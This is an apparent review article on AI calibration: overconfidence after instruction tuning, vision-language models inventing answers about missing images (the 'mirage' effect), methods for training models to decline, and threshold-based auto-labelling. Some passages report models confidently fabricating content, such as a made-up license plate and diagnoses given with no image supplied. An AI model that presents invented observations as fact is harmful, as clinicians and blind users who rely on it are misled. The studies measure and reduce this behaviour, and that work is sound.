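Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, used MMLU, a text-only set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, to compare six models before and after instruction tuning. Average accuracy rose from 68% to 72%, but expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 6% to 19%. Putting the questions in the usual chat format raised ECE to 22%. One explanation in earlier work is that this training rewards answers that people prefer, and the systems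 that score the answers tend to give confident ones higher scores whether or not they are right.

The chat format affects a model's confidence partly because it marks who gave an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a question and an answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. The models gave the same answer higher confidence when it appeared as their own reply. The average difference was 16 percentage points when the researchers read the confidence from token probabilities, 18 when the models stated a percentage, and 27 when the models chose from phrases such as "somewhat high".

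This suggests pasting the model's answer into a new message as if the user had written it. ECE was 10 to 26 points lower when the answer was presented as the user's, but that probably overstates the benefit because the test asked about all four options for every question. Three quarters of the answers were therefore wrong, and almost anything that lowers confidence would have lowered the ECE. In practice, a user asks only about the answer the model chose, which is right more often. One of the medical prompts in *Separating Capability from Confidence* attributes the answer to "someone", but the bias has been measured only on text.

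Difficulty also affects overconfidence. Michael and colleagues preregistered their analysis and tested eleven chat models on text-only questions. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic puzzles, where accuracy was 59%, and underconfident on easier questions about science and reading passages.

Those tests differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues devised a test in which only the difficulty varies. The model is given a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at which they will die, and states how likely the guess is to be within a certain number of years of the correct age. Official life tables give the true probability. For a margin of 1 year, average confidence was 34% and the true probability was 10%. For a margin of 20 years, average confidence was 81% and the true probability was 92%. Confidence rose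 as the task got easier, but by less than the true probability did.

The medical results fit this pattern, with MedGemma's ECE before retraining rising from 15% to 66% as its accuracy fell from 71% to 24%. A hospital that checks a model's calibration on routine scans could therefore badly misjudge how far to trust the model's confidence on unusual ones, where clinicians are most likely to want a second opinion.

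Models that reason before answering did much better on the life-expectancy test. Their average ECE was 4%, compared with 15% for the other chat models, and their confidence followed the true probability more closely. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so current ones may do better still. But estimating a lifespan means recalling and combining statistics, with no image to misread. In the medical tests by Byun and colleagues, prompting models to reason first made little or no difference to calibration.

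### What people do with the number

Most of this research assumes that clinicians will make better decisions if they see well-calibrated confidence. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), for example, trains a model to attach a confidence to each report or sentence so that clinicians can quickly find the statements that need checking. This benefit is expected, but experiments that measured what people did have had more mixed results.

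*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) tested a system for breast cancer care that was right about 80% of the time. When it displayed low confidence, participants agreed with it less often and took longer to make a diagnosis, but the extra time had no statistically significant effect on their accuracy. When it displayed high confidence, their accuracy fell slightly, and the researchers suggest they may have relied on the system too much.

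Displayed confidence can also change what people believe about a system without changing how well they use it. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), users rated the AI as more accurate after seeing its confidence levels alongside estimates of their own performance. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which stated confidence influenced whether people thought an answer was right, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted it. It also describes a study in which hedged answers made people less confident and less likely to accept the answers, but no more accurate.

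*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) compared the diagnoses of 16 clinicians with and without an AI assistant. The clinicians were significantly more confident with the assistant, but not significantly more accurate, though a study this small could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. The study also didn't isolate the effect of displaying the AI's confidence, so other features of the assistant may have made the clinicians more confident.

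Knowing exactly which of the model's answers are wrong helps only if the person can correct them. *Referential Uncertainty* also cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which decisions didn't improve because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. Suppose a model defers 20 scans to a clinician and would have been right on 60% of them. A clinician who is right on 90% would make 6 fewer errors than the model, while one who is right on 65% would make only 1 fewer after reviewing all 20.

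A system can also withhold its doubtful answers instead of showing them with a low confidence. Tang and Chen cite a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which this kind of deferral reduced the overall harm from people following wrong AI predictions but increased false negatives, where the reader misses a condition that is present. A hospital considering such a system should therefore count missed conditions separately from false alarms, because total errors could fall even as missed conditions, the more dangerous kind, rise.

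## Open-ended answers that the image does not support

If a clinician asks a chat model whether a chest X-ray shows a fracture but the X-ray fails to upload, the model may still describe the X-ray in detail and give a diagnosis. The same can happen if the image is black, belongs to another patient or shows a different part of the body.

Better calibration doesn't solve this. If 90% of such X-rays show no fracture, a model that answers "no fracture" with 90% confidence is calibrated, but its answer is a guess that contains no information about this patient, even if it turns out to be correct. The only useful reply is that the image doesn't show what the question asks about. The clinician can then send the X-ray again.

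### The mirage effect

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) gave the name "mirage" to cases where a model describes an image that nobody provided and expresses no uncertainty. The paper distinguishes this from hallucination, in which a model adds invented details to a real image or task.

The Phantom-0 test has 200 questions about images that are not provided, such as "What is the license plate number shown?" The questions cover 20 categories. Another model classified each response as a mirage unless the response mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. For example, Gemini 3 Pro answered the license plate question with a Texas number, BYR 3342.

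Mirage rates were higher when the prompt included a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, reaching 90% to 100% for most models. The same models mentioned the missing image more often in the companies' own chat apps than through an API. But adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the message removed that advantage, and software that adds such a line automatically could have the same effect when an upload fails.

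In medicine, the invented findings were often serious. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any image. The model named a disease more often than it reported a normal result or refused combined, and heart attack and melanoma were among its most frequent diagnoses.

Ordinary accuracy tests can miss the problem because many of their answers are easy to guess. On six benchmarks, four models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. Some of this accuracy comes from chance, since random guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right. But a small text-only model, trained on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark, beat radiologists on new questions by more than 10%.

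Users can measure mirages without labels by sending questions with no image or an unrelated one, because the model should refuse every time. To measure false refusals, where the model declines even though the image shows the answer, they need images that someone has checked.

### Training a model to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way models learn. Training usually minimises $-\log p$ for the correct answer. If $A$ is the answer, $Q$ the question and $V$ the image, the best model that uses the image beats the best model that ignores it by an average of

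$$I(A;V \mid Q) = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q,V)$$

The two terms on the right are the entropy of the answer given only the question and its entropy given both the question and the image. Suppose the image always shows whether there is a fracture. If the answers are split evenly between "yes" and "no", using the image improves the loss by 0.69. If 90% of the answers are "no", it improves the loss by only 0.33. So when the answer is easy to guess from the question, training does little to reward a model for using the image. Ordinary training data also pair every question with the right image, so training never penalises a model for answering when the image is blank.

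Their method, TIDE, has two stages:

1. Adjust the component that passes image features to the language model, so that each question matches its own image better than other images.
2. Show the model each training question four times: with the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. Train it to answer with the right image and decline with the other three.

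The second stage seems to account for most of the reduction in mirages. Ahmed and colleagues prove that contrasting right and wrong images rules out models that ignore the image, but the proof covers a different loss from the one they use in the first stage. When they trained a model with the loss from the proof, mirages stayed near their original level.

TIDE was tested on 1,000 new questions from ten fields, including radiology and scanned documents, again with four images per question. A mirage here is an answer that treats a black or wrong image as if it supported the question. The table gives percentages. The two InternVL3 runs differed only in their random seed.

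| Model | Mirages before | Mirages after | False refusals after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, average of four runs | 45.0 | 9.4 | 14.8 | 47.0 | 49.1 |
| InternVL3-8B, one run | 70.7 | 13.5 | 6.2 | 52.9 | 49.6 |
| InternVL3-8B, another run | 70.7 | 2.9 | 44.3 | 52.9 | 35.9 |

Across all 15 runs of ten models, mirage rates fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Accuracy rose in seven runs and fell in eight. The mirage rates are probably too high, because the model that judged the answers counted more mirages than human markers did.

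False refusals are the main drawback, and their rate varies widely between runs. After training, a user can adjust the balance between false refusals and mirages by making the first word of a refusal less likely. In one Qwen run, this cut false refusals from 29% to 10% but raised mirages from 6% to 10%.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often images are missing or wrong. Before training, Qwen refused 2.6% of valid images. If a mirage costs 20 times as much as a false refusal, the average Qwen run pays off when more than about 1.7% of images are invalid. If it costs five times as much, the figure is about 6.4%. (This assumes the same mix of black and wrong images as in the test, and ignores the small change in accuracy.)

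That mix matters because TIDE works best on the easiest cases. For Qwen, mirages fell from 74% to 0.4% on black images and from 24% to 3.5% on wrong images of a different kind. On wrong images of the same kind, such as an X-ray of the wrong patient, they fell only from 38% to 24%. A program can catch missing and black images without training, by checking that a file has arrived and isn't all one colour, but it can't so easily catch the wrong patient's X-ray.

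In a smaller test, fine-tuning Qwen only on valid images raised its accuracy from 49% to 56%, but also raised its mirage rate from 45% to 96%. A clinic that fine-tunes a model only on its own correctly matched scans could therefore make it more accurate in tests but much less safe when an upload fails. Adding general examples of unanswerable questions to the training data left the mirage rate at 77%. Adding black images and wrong images lowered it to 6%, and even randomly chosen wrong images worked.

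As an alternative to retraining, Ahmed and colleagues used SigLIP as a separate filter to reject images that matched the question poorly. The filter achieved the same 6% mirage rate as one retrained Qwen model, with slightly fewer false refusals, but the filtered model got only 38% of valid questions right, compared with 45% for the retrained one. On models that started with more mirages, retraining usually did better than the filter at the same rate of false refusals.

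### Physics videos with no determinable outcome

Even a valid image or video may not show enough to answer a question. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested this with 1,404 pairs of items made with a physics simulator. In half of the pairs, the question is the same in both items, but one video shows the outcome and the other doesn't. For example, a wall hides a collision, or the video stops before tumbling dice settle. In the other pairs, the video is complete in both items, but one question is unanswerable, such as one about a ball of a colour that doesn't appear.

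Their score rewards a model only if it separates the two kinds of item. If $a$ is its accuracy on answerable items, $d_u$ the share of unanswerable items it declines and $d_a$ the share of answerable items it declines, the score is

$$a \times \max(0,\; d_u - d_a)$$

A model scores 0 if it always declines or never declines, and a perfect model scores 1. When the prompt didn't mention declining, the best of 16 models scored 0.292. In a sample of the unsupported answers from six models, 87% to 99% described things that weren't in the video.

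Pramono and colleagues then told the models to answer "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient. The table gives the percentage of items the models declined to answer, with and without this instruction.

| Model | Unanswerable, no instruction | Unanswerable, with instruction | Answerable, no instruction | Answerable, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49 | 78 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
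| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 | 83 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18 | 64 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 28 | 39 | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43 | 76 | 2.8 | 25.6 |

Adding one sentence to the prompt made the Gemini models and GPT-5 Pro correctly refuse far more often, with little increase in refusals of answerable items. The small models at the bottom of the table gained less or refused many more answerable items. Ahmed and colleagues found something similar with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where an instruction to decline cut mirages to 7% but produced 38% false refusals. It therefore makes sense to try an instruction before retraining, and to check how it affects answerable questions, especially with a small model.

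The averages in the table don't show that the models declined impossible questions about four times as often as questions whose answer was missing from the video. A user who tests a model only with absurd questions would overestimate how often it declines when an image shows too little to answer the question.

### Internal signs that evidence is missing

Pramono and colleagues trained a simple classifier, or probe, to tell whether a video was answerable from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes between its input and its answer. With Qwen3-VL 8B, a probe trained on videos that stopped early had an AUROC of 0.88 on videos with walls, and one trained on videos with walls had an AUROC of 0.76 on videos that stopped early. Both figures stayed almost the same for videos where the model had answered instead of declining. The hidden states therefore differed between answerable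 and unanswerable videos even when the answers showed no sign of a problem.

These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers used the test labels to choose which layer of the model to probe. But the probe worked on videos without walls, so it was not merely detecting walls.

A probe could still pick up a difference that has no effect on the answer. To test this, Pramono and colleagues averaged the hidden states for unanswerable videos, subtracted the average for answerable ones, and added the difference to the hidden states while the model wrote new answers. With the "I don't know" instruction in the prompt, this raised refusals of answerable videos from 11% to 60%. Subtracting the difference lowered refusals of unanswerable videos from 67% to 27%, so it affects whether the model declines. Without the instruction, adding the difference raised refusals of answerable videos only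 from 0% to 1%, although in another model, LLaVA-Video, it worked with either prompt.

Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, turn this kind of intervention into a method for reducing unsupported answers. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a hidden state into a small number of active features. On a set of answerable and unanswerable questions, they find features that are most active when the model correctly declines and others that are most active when it answers correctly. While the model processes a new prompt, Dr. No changes its hidden state $h$ to

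$$h + g\,\alpha\,(v_{\text{decline}} - v_{\text{answer}})$$

Here the two $v$ terms are the directions of the chosen features, $\alpha$ sets the strength, and $g$ is between 0 and 1. It is higher when the features linked to declining are already active, which limits the effect on answerable questions.

The table shows results for a version of LLaVA on UNK-VQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with an "Unanswerable" option. The entropy method rejects answers whose token probabilities are widely spread.

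| Method | Answerable questions right (%) | Unanswerable questions declined (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37.5 | 33.2 |
| Instruction to decline | 6.1 | 93.8 |
| Entropy threshold | 29.0 | 49.8 |
| Dr. No | 31.5 | 50.3 |

In a set of 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions, Dr. No would decline 17 more of the unanswerable ones and lose 6 right answers. Its advantage over the much simpler entropy threshold is about 2.5 right answers per 100.

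The benefit also depends on why a question is unanswerable. On a second benchmark, Hasanov and colleagues measured how often the model both answered a valid question and declined its unanswerable counterpart. When the image didn't fit the question, Dr. No raised this rate from 53% to 58%. When the right option was missing from the list, the rate with Dr. No was only 30%, compared with 41% for a threshold on token probabilities. The method also requires access to the model's hidden states and a sparse autoencoder trained for that model, so people who use a closed model through a company's interface can't use it.

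### Deciding which captions to accept

A caption is harder to score than a choice from a list because many captions can be right for the same image. There is no fixed set of answers over which to compute a softmax. Selective captioning means accepting some captions and rejecting others, usually based on a score from a separate model.

The simplest score is a CLIP-type model's cosine similarity between the image and the caption. Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Data to Say No*, found that these similarities vary a lot even among images that match their descriptions equally well, so a single threshold works poorly. Their method, MA-PaPSP, adds a collection of images with captions:

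1. Find the examples in the collection that are most similar to the new image.
2. Average the embeddings of their captions, giving more weight to closer matches.
3. Compare the new caption with this average.
4. Make altered versions of the new caption by replacing its nouns, compare them with the average too, and put the similarities through a softmax.

Suppose a model sees a photograph of a girl with a dog and writes the caption "A girl walking a cat". The retrieved captions mostly mention dogs. If one of the altered captions says "dog", it fits the average better than the original caption does, so the original gets a low score and the user rejects it.

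The method needs no training and no record of which captions were right or wrong, but it needs a suitable collection of image-caption pairs. Sarkar and colleagues used about 15 million general pairs from the web. On COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, this worked better than 110,000 pairs from COCO itself. Setting a threshold for a target error rate would still require captions that a person has checked.

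With captions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, selective risk averaged over all answer rates fell from 10.2% to 6.6% on COCO and from 10.6% to 9.2% on Flickr30K, another set of photographs. On chest X-rays, the general collection lowered selective risk only from 26.4% to 25.2% on one dataset and slightly raised it on another, while collections of X-rays roughly halved it on both. A user with specialised images should therefore expect to collect examples of the same kind.

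For these error rates, Sarkar and colleagues counted a caption as wrong if its wording overlapped too little with reference captions. This measure could miss an invented detail or reject a correct caption that used unusual words. The method also gives the whole caption one score, which is of limited use when a long description is mostly right but misstates the dose on a medicine bottle.

### When the user can't check the image

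Blind people use multimodal chat models to read labels, choose clothes and understand photographs. They often can't tell that a photograph came out black or that the camera missed the label, so they may not notice when the model gives an answer the image doesn't support. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) cites an experiment in which blind and low-vision people identified only half of an object recogniser's mistakes on common foods, even after repeated attempts. It also reports that most apps offer few features to help with errors, such as confidence scores or alternative descriptions.

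Many users are cautious, but not always where the risk is greatest. In the diary study *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (2025), participants rated their trust at an average of 3.75 out of 5 over 48 uses. *Say It My Way* (2026) found that blind users checked text reading less often than descriptions or the locations of objects. One participant trusted the text read from packages because they assumed "the app would not invent information". The license plate in Asadi and colleagues' tests shows that this assumption is unsafe.

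Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tested whether comparing several descriptions helps people spot unreliable claims. Fifteen blind and low-vision people each judged descriptions of nine difficult images, including blurry photographs, charts and a medicine bottle. They got one description for three of the images, a list of nine descriptions for another three (three each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and a summary of where nine such descriptions agreed and disagreed for the other three. They had up to four minutes per image to point out claims that seemed unreliable.

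| What participants received | Claims flagged per image | Perceived reliability (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 5.78 |
| List of nine | 2.24 | 4.76 |
| Summary of the nine | 2.62 | 3.93 |

Participants flagged about five times as many claims with the summary as with one description. That overstates how much better they became at finding errors, because nine descriptions contain more errors than one. But most of the flags were justified, since only 13 of the 104 factual claims that participants flagged with the summary were sound.

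People who saw only one description had little evidence for judging its reliability. They most often flagged a lack of detail, which is a poor guide because mirages can be very detailed. One participant considered a chart description very reliable because it contained no hedging, although it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors.

The study can't show whether people would distrust good descriptions too much, because Chen and colleagues chose images likely to cause disagreement. Comparing models also can't reveal a mistake they all make. Comparison may still work well when the image is missing, because models often invent different details. When Asadi and colleagues asked about a nonexistent tissue slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

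Nine descriptions take time to generate, and thirteen of the fifteen participants found the full list too much to process with a screen reader. Eleven preferred the summary. An app could use the summary only when an error would be serious, such as when identifying medicine.

A model that declines more often would also help blind users, but only if its refusals are useful. Blind people's photos are often blurred or badly framed. When Ahmed and colleagues blurred valid images, false refusals by one of their retrained models rose from 29% to 63%. Some of those refusals may be right, because heavy blur can hide the answer. But a blind user needs to know whether to hold the camera still, move it or turn on a light. The refusals in TIDE's training give as reasons only that the image is blank or doesn't show what the question asks about.

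## Accepting automatic labels without human checks

When a zero-shot model labels a large collection of images for training, nobody checks most of the labels. A program keeps every label with a confidence above some threshold, discards the rest, and trains a second model on the labels that remain. Developers also use a model's scores to decide which images from the web to include in a training set.

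A confidence threshold removes low-confidence labels, so the errors that remain are high-confidence ones. Suppose a model labels 10,000 photographs of roofs, and 6,000 of the labels meet a confidence threshold of 0.95. If only 75% of those are right, as in the earlier example of overconfidence, 1,500 wrong labels go into the training set.

These errors do more harm than random ones would, because they form a consistent pattern that the second model can learn. If the first model labels most roofs that have solar panels as "damaged", the second learns to do the same. Testing the second model on held-back photographs that were also labelled automatically doesn't help, because those labels contain the same mistake. A second model that copied the first exactly would score 100% on this test and still be wrong about a quarter of the photographs.

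The errors can also last a long time. *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling* (Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) points out that datasets tend to outlive the models trained on them. Researchers still use ImageNet as a benchmark fifteen years after its first release.

### Setting the threshold with a validation sample

Their paper studies threshold-based auto-labelling, which commercial services such as Amazon's SageMaker Ground Truth use in some form. The user sets an error limit, such as 5%, and the program tries to label as many items as it can within that limit:

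1. People label a random sample of the collection, called the validation sample, and a second set of items that trains a classifier.
2. For each possible threshold, the program calculates the error rate among the validation items above it and adds a safety margin.
3. The program takes the lowest threshold at which this total is within the limit, and labels every item in the collection that scores above it.
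4. People label some of the remaining items, the classifier trains again, and the program repeats steps 2 and 3 on what is left.

The classifier learns from human labels, so it isn't zero-shot, but the second and third steps work for any model that gives a confidence.

The safety margin is a quarter of the standard deviation of the error estimate. Suppose the error limit is 5%, 400 validation items score above 0.90, and 16 of them have wrong labels. The measured error rate is 4% and the margin adds about 0.25 percentage points, so the 0.90 threshold passes. If only 25 items score above 0.90 and one has a wrong label, the measured rate is still 4% and the margin adds about 1 point. The threshold just passes, although the true error rate could easily be 10%. The program therefore also rejects thresholds with too few validation items above them.

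In theory, the number of validation labels needed grows with the square of the precision required. Keeping the true error rate within 1 point of the measured one takes about four times as many labels as keeping it within 2 points. Vishwakarma and colleagues also prove that no threshold-based method can do much better.

The number of classes matters a great deal because the experiments set a separate threshold for each class. On film reviews, which have two classes (positive and negative), 200 validation labels were enough to label 68% of the collection with an error rate of 2.3%, below the 5% limit. Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes, was much harder. The classifier used CLIP's image embeddings and trained on up to 10,000 human labels. The table shows the results, in percent, for an error limit of 10%.

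| Validation labels | Share labelled, no margin | Error rate, no margin | Share labelled, with margin | Error rate, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 4,000 | 0.7 | 13.9 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| 6,000 | 17.3 | 14.2 | 10.2 | 10.6 |
| 8,000 | 36.4 | 14.0 | 25.8 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 43.8 | 13.4 | 32.2 | 9.0 |

With 2,000 validation labels, each class had about ten, which was too few to accept any threshold. With 10,000, the program stayed within the limit but labelled only a third of the images. So 20,000 human labels yielded at most about 32,000 automatic ones.

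Without the margin, the error rate stayed well above the limit no matter how many labels the program had. Choosing the lowest threshold that passes favours thresholds that passed by luck, and with 200 classes there are many chances for this to happen.

### Why overconfidence leaves fewer usable labels

Suppose a model is right on 700 of 1,000 images. If nearly all of its right predictions have a confidence above 0.6 and nearly all of its wrong ones fall below, a threshold of 0.6 yields almost 700 correct labels. Now suppose the model is overconfident and gives a confidence above 0.99 to 400 of its right predictions and 100 of its wrong ones. Even a threshold of 0.99 then leaves an error rate of 20%. To get down to 5%, the program has to search for a threshold even closer to 1. It may find one that only a few dozen images exceed, or it may not find one at all.

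*Pearls from Pebbles* (Vishwakarma, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect. One test ran a single round of auto-labelling on CIFAR-10 with a classifier that was right on 55% of the images. With ordinary softmax confidence and an error limit of 5%, the program labelled only 2.9% of the images, and 10% of those labels were wrong.

They therefore trained a small network, called Colander, to produce a better confidence score from the classifier's last two layers. If $P$ is the share of validation images above the threshold and $E$ is the error rate among them, training minimises

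$$-P + \lambda E$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily errors count. (Training uses smoothed versions of $P$ and $E$, because the exact ones change in jumps.) Colander learns from half of the validation labels, and the program sets the threshold on the other half. In the single-round test, it labelled 50% of the images with an error rate of 3.4%. A classifier that is wrong almost half the time can therefore still label half a collection well, provided its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

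The next table compares confidence scores over the full procedure with a 5% limit. Each cell gives the share of images labelled, then the error rate, both in percent.

| Confidence score | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 85.0 / 4.1 | 14.0 / 4.8 | 32.6 / 11.1 |
| Softmax with temperature scaling | 94.2 / 7.8 | 23.2 / 7.3 | 37.4 / 16.3 |
| Colander | 95.6 / 4.2 | 78.5 / 3.0 | 59.2 / 1.4 |

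Temperature scaling let the program label more images, but the error rate exceeded the limit on all three datasets. As before, scaling did little to improve the ranking. It may also have made the thresholds less reliable, because fitting the temperature uses validation labels that would otherwise help set them.

Colander cannot help a user who has no labels. On CIFAR-10, it used up to 10,000 labels to train the classifier, 8,000 for validation and 2,000 to choose settings such as $\lambda$.

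### A zero-shot test on object detection

In *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection*, Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues (2025) used zero-shot models to name the objects in four public image collections and draw a box around each one. They then trained small, fast detectors on these labels alone, without any human labels. All four authors work at Voxel51, which makes software for managing image datasets and so has a commercial interest in automatic labelling.

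By one estimate, people would need about 6,700 hours to draw the 3.4 million boxes, and a labelling service would charge about $124,000. The zero-shot model YOLO-World drew them in 76 minutes on one rented processor, for $1.18.

The table shows how the automatic labels compared with human labels, which were treated as correct, at a low and a high threshold. The detector score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and reports fewer that aren't there.

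| Collection | Threshold | Labels that are right (%) | Objects labelled (%) | Detector score | Score with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web photographs, 20 classes (VOC) | 0.2 | 60 | 89 | 0.715 | 0.756 |
| Web photographs, 20 classes (VOC) | 0.8 | 94 | 56 | 0.612 | 0.756 |
| Everyday scenes, 80 classes (COCO) | 0.2 | 56 | 67 | 0.460 | 0.496 |
| Everyday scenes, 80 classes (COCO) | 0.8 | 94 | 30 | 0.404 | 0.496 |
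| Driving scenes, 10 classes (BDD) | 0.2 | 80 | 25 | 0.271 | 0.434 |
| Driving scenes, 10 classes (BDD) | 0.8 | 95 | 1.5 | 0.247 | 0.434 |

The high threshold gave much cleaner labels but worse detectors for every labelling model and collection they compared. This is probably because dropping a doubtful box leaves the image in the training set with an unmarked object, which teaches the detector to treat such objects as background. When the task is to classify whole images, dropping a doubtful image loses only that example. Someone who labels objects this way should therefore set the threshold lower than the harm from a wrong label would suggest.

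The detectors trained on automatic labels came fairly close to matching those trained on human labels on web photographs and everyday scenes, but fell far short on driving scenes, probably because the labelling model had seen few images taken from a car.

A threshold also means different things in different collections. At 0.8, YOLO-World's labels were right 94% of the time on everyday scenes but only 33% of the time on LVIS, a collection with 1,203 classes. (Some of the LVIS labels that count as wrong are probably right, because the human annotators missed some objects.)

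The averages hide classes on which detectors scored zero. A detector trained on human labels scored 0.756 on dining tables, while those trained on YOLO-World's labels scored 0.706 at a threshold of 0.2, 0.475 at 0.5 and zero at 0.8. In the driving scenes, detectors trained on YOLO-World's labels scored zero on riders at all three thresholds, compared with 0.313 for human labels. Griffin and colleagues suggest that more descriptive class names might fix such gaps, but a user would first have to notice them.

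The recommended setting, YOLO-World at 0.2, came from comparing hundreds of trained detectors on collections that people had already labelled. The $1.18 doesn't include the cost of those labels. A user with an unusual collection can copy the setting but won't know whether the results will be closer to those on the web photographs or those on the driving scenes.

### What a CLIP score removes from web data

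Builders of web datasets apply thresholds to a different score, the cosine similarity between an image and its text. Many of the short texts attached to images on web pages describe them badly or not at all. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, explain how builders have used OpenAI's CLIP to score these pairs and remove those with low similarity. The threshold was 0.3 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for LAION-2B, two datasets used to train many of the CLIP models in earlier sections. DataComp, a benchmark for building such datasets, keeps the top 30% of its pairs, a threshold of 0.243 for the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP.

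None of these thresholds corresponds to a known error rate. The builders picked them because models trained on the filtered data did well on tests such as zero-shot ImageNet classification. The finished dataset contains no record of pairs that the filter wrongly discarded.

Hong and colleagues ran the DataComp filter on 12.8 million pairs and compared the data before and after filtering. The filter kept 30% of pairs overall, 48% of those with English text, and only about one in five of those with text in other languages. This raised the English share of the texts from about 36% to about 57%. Pairs from websites in non-Western countries passed less often than pairs from Western ones. Stock photo sites had by far the highest pass rate of any type of website.

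The filter also changed which people appear in the data. Texts with words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" passed much less often than texts with other words for groups of people. Among images in which face-analysis software found exactly one face, male faces outnumbered female faces by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterwards. Images of older women and younger men passed less often than images of older men and younger women.

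As with unequal answer rates, a difference in pass rates doesn't prove that the filter made more mistakes on one group. Some kinds of website may have worse descriptions, and a good filter would remove more of those. The audit didn't measure how many of the discarded texts described their images correctly, and it inferred gender and age with software that makes mistakes. But whatever the cause, a model trained on the filtered data will have fewer training examples from groups with lower pass rates, and may perform worse on them. The groups with fewer images to begin with often lost the largest share.

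### Estimating accuracy without labels

A user who has labelled a collection automatically will want to know how many of the labels are wrong. The easiest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence. Let $c_i$ be the confidence of prediction $i$, and let $a_i$ be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - a_i)$$

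Using a model's average confidence to estimate its accuracy gives an error equal to its average overconfidence, which is the amount the user is trying to discover. In the first section's example of 100 predictions, average confidence was 83% and accuracy was 69%, so the estimate would be 14 points too high. Tuning the model on unlabelled images can make the estimate worse. If only labels with a confidence of at least 0.95 are kept, their average confidence is at least 95% however many are wrong.

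Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose a better estimate called average thresholded confidence (ATC). It needs labelled images from some older dataset, known as the source, but none from the new collection:

1. Run the model on the source images and measure its accuracy. Say it is right on 800 of 1,000.
2. Sort the source images by confidence and find the threshold that 800 of them exceed. Say it is 0.62.
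3. Run the model on the new images and count how many exceed 0.62. If 6,500 of 10,000 do, the estimated accuracy is 65%.

The method allows for some wrong predictions above the 0.62 threshold. In the source data, perhaps 90 wrong predictions lie above it and 90 right ones lie below it, so the two kinds of mistake cancel. The estimate is good if they also cancel in the new collection. If the new images produce more wrong predictions above the threshold than right ones below it, the estimate will be too high.

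The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy. The classifiers were trained on source data, and their confidence was corrected by temperature scaling on the source. This version of ATC scores each prediction by its entropy instead of its top confidence.

| New images | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| Other collections of ImageNet classes | 6.0 | 0.8 |
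| Satellite images (FMoW) | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Animal classes, familiar kinds of animal | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Animal classes, new kinds of animal | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Object classes, new kinds of object | 29.9 | 18.3 |

ATC estimated accuracy much better than average confidence did in every row. But when a class contained kinds of animal or object that weren't in the source data, its estimates were still off by 11 to 18 points, so an estimate of 95% could mean a true accuracy of 80%. Zero-shot users may also have larger differences between their source and target data than these tests had. Their source would often be a public dataset with a different list of classes, which also affects a CLIP-type model's confidence.

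A second approach compares several models. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) measures how often pairs of neural networks make the same prediction, which requires no labels. For many kinds of distribution shift, plotting each pair's agreement on new images against its agreement on source images gave almost a straight line, after a standard rescaling of the percentages. The accuracies of the individual networks also lay on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept.

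A user can therefore fit the line to the agreements and use it to predict accuracy. If $\Phi^{-1}$ is the rescaling (the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve), the prediction is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{source accuracy}) + b$$

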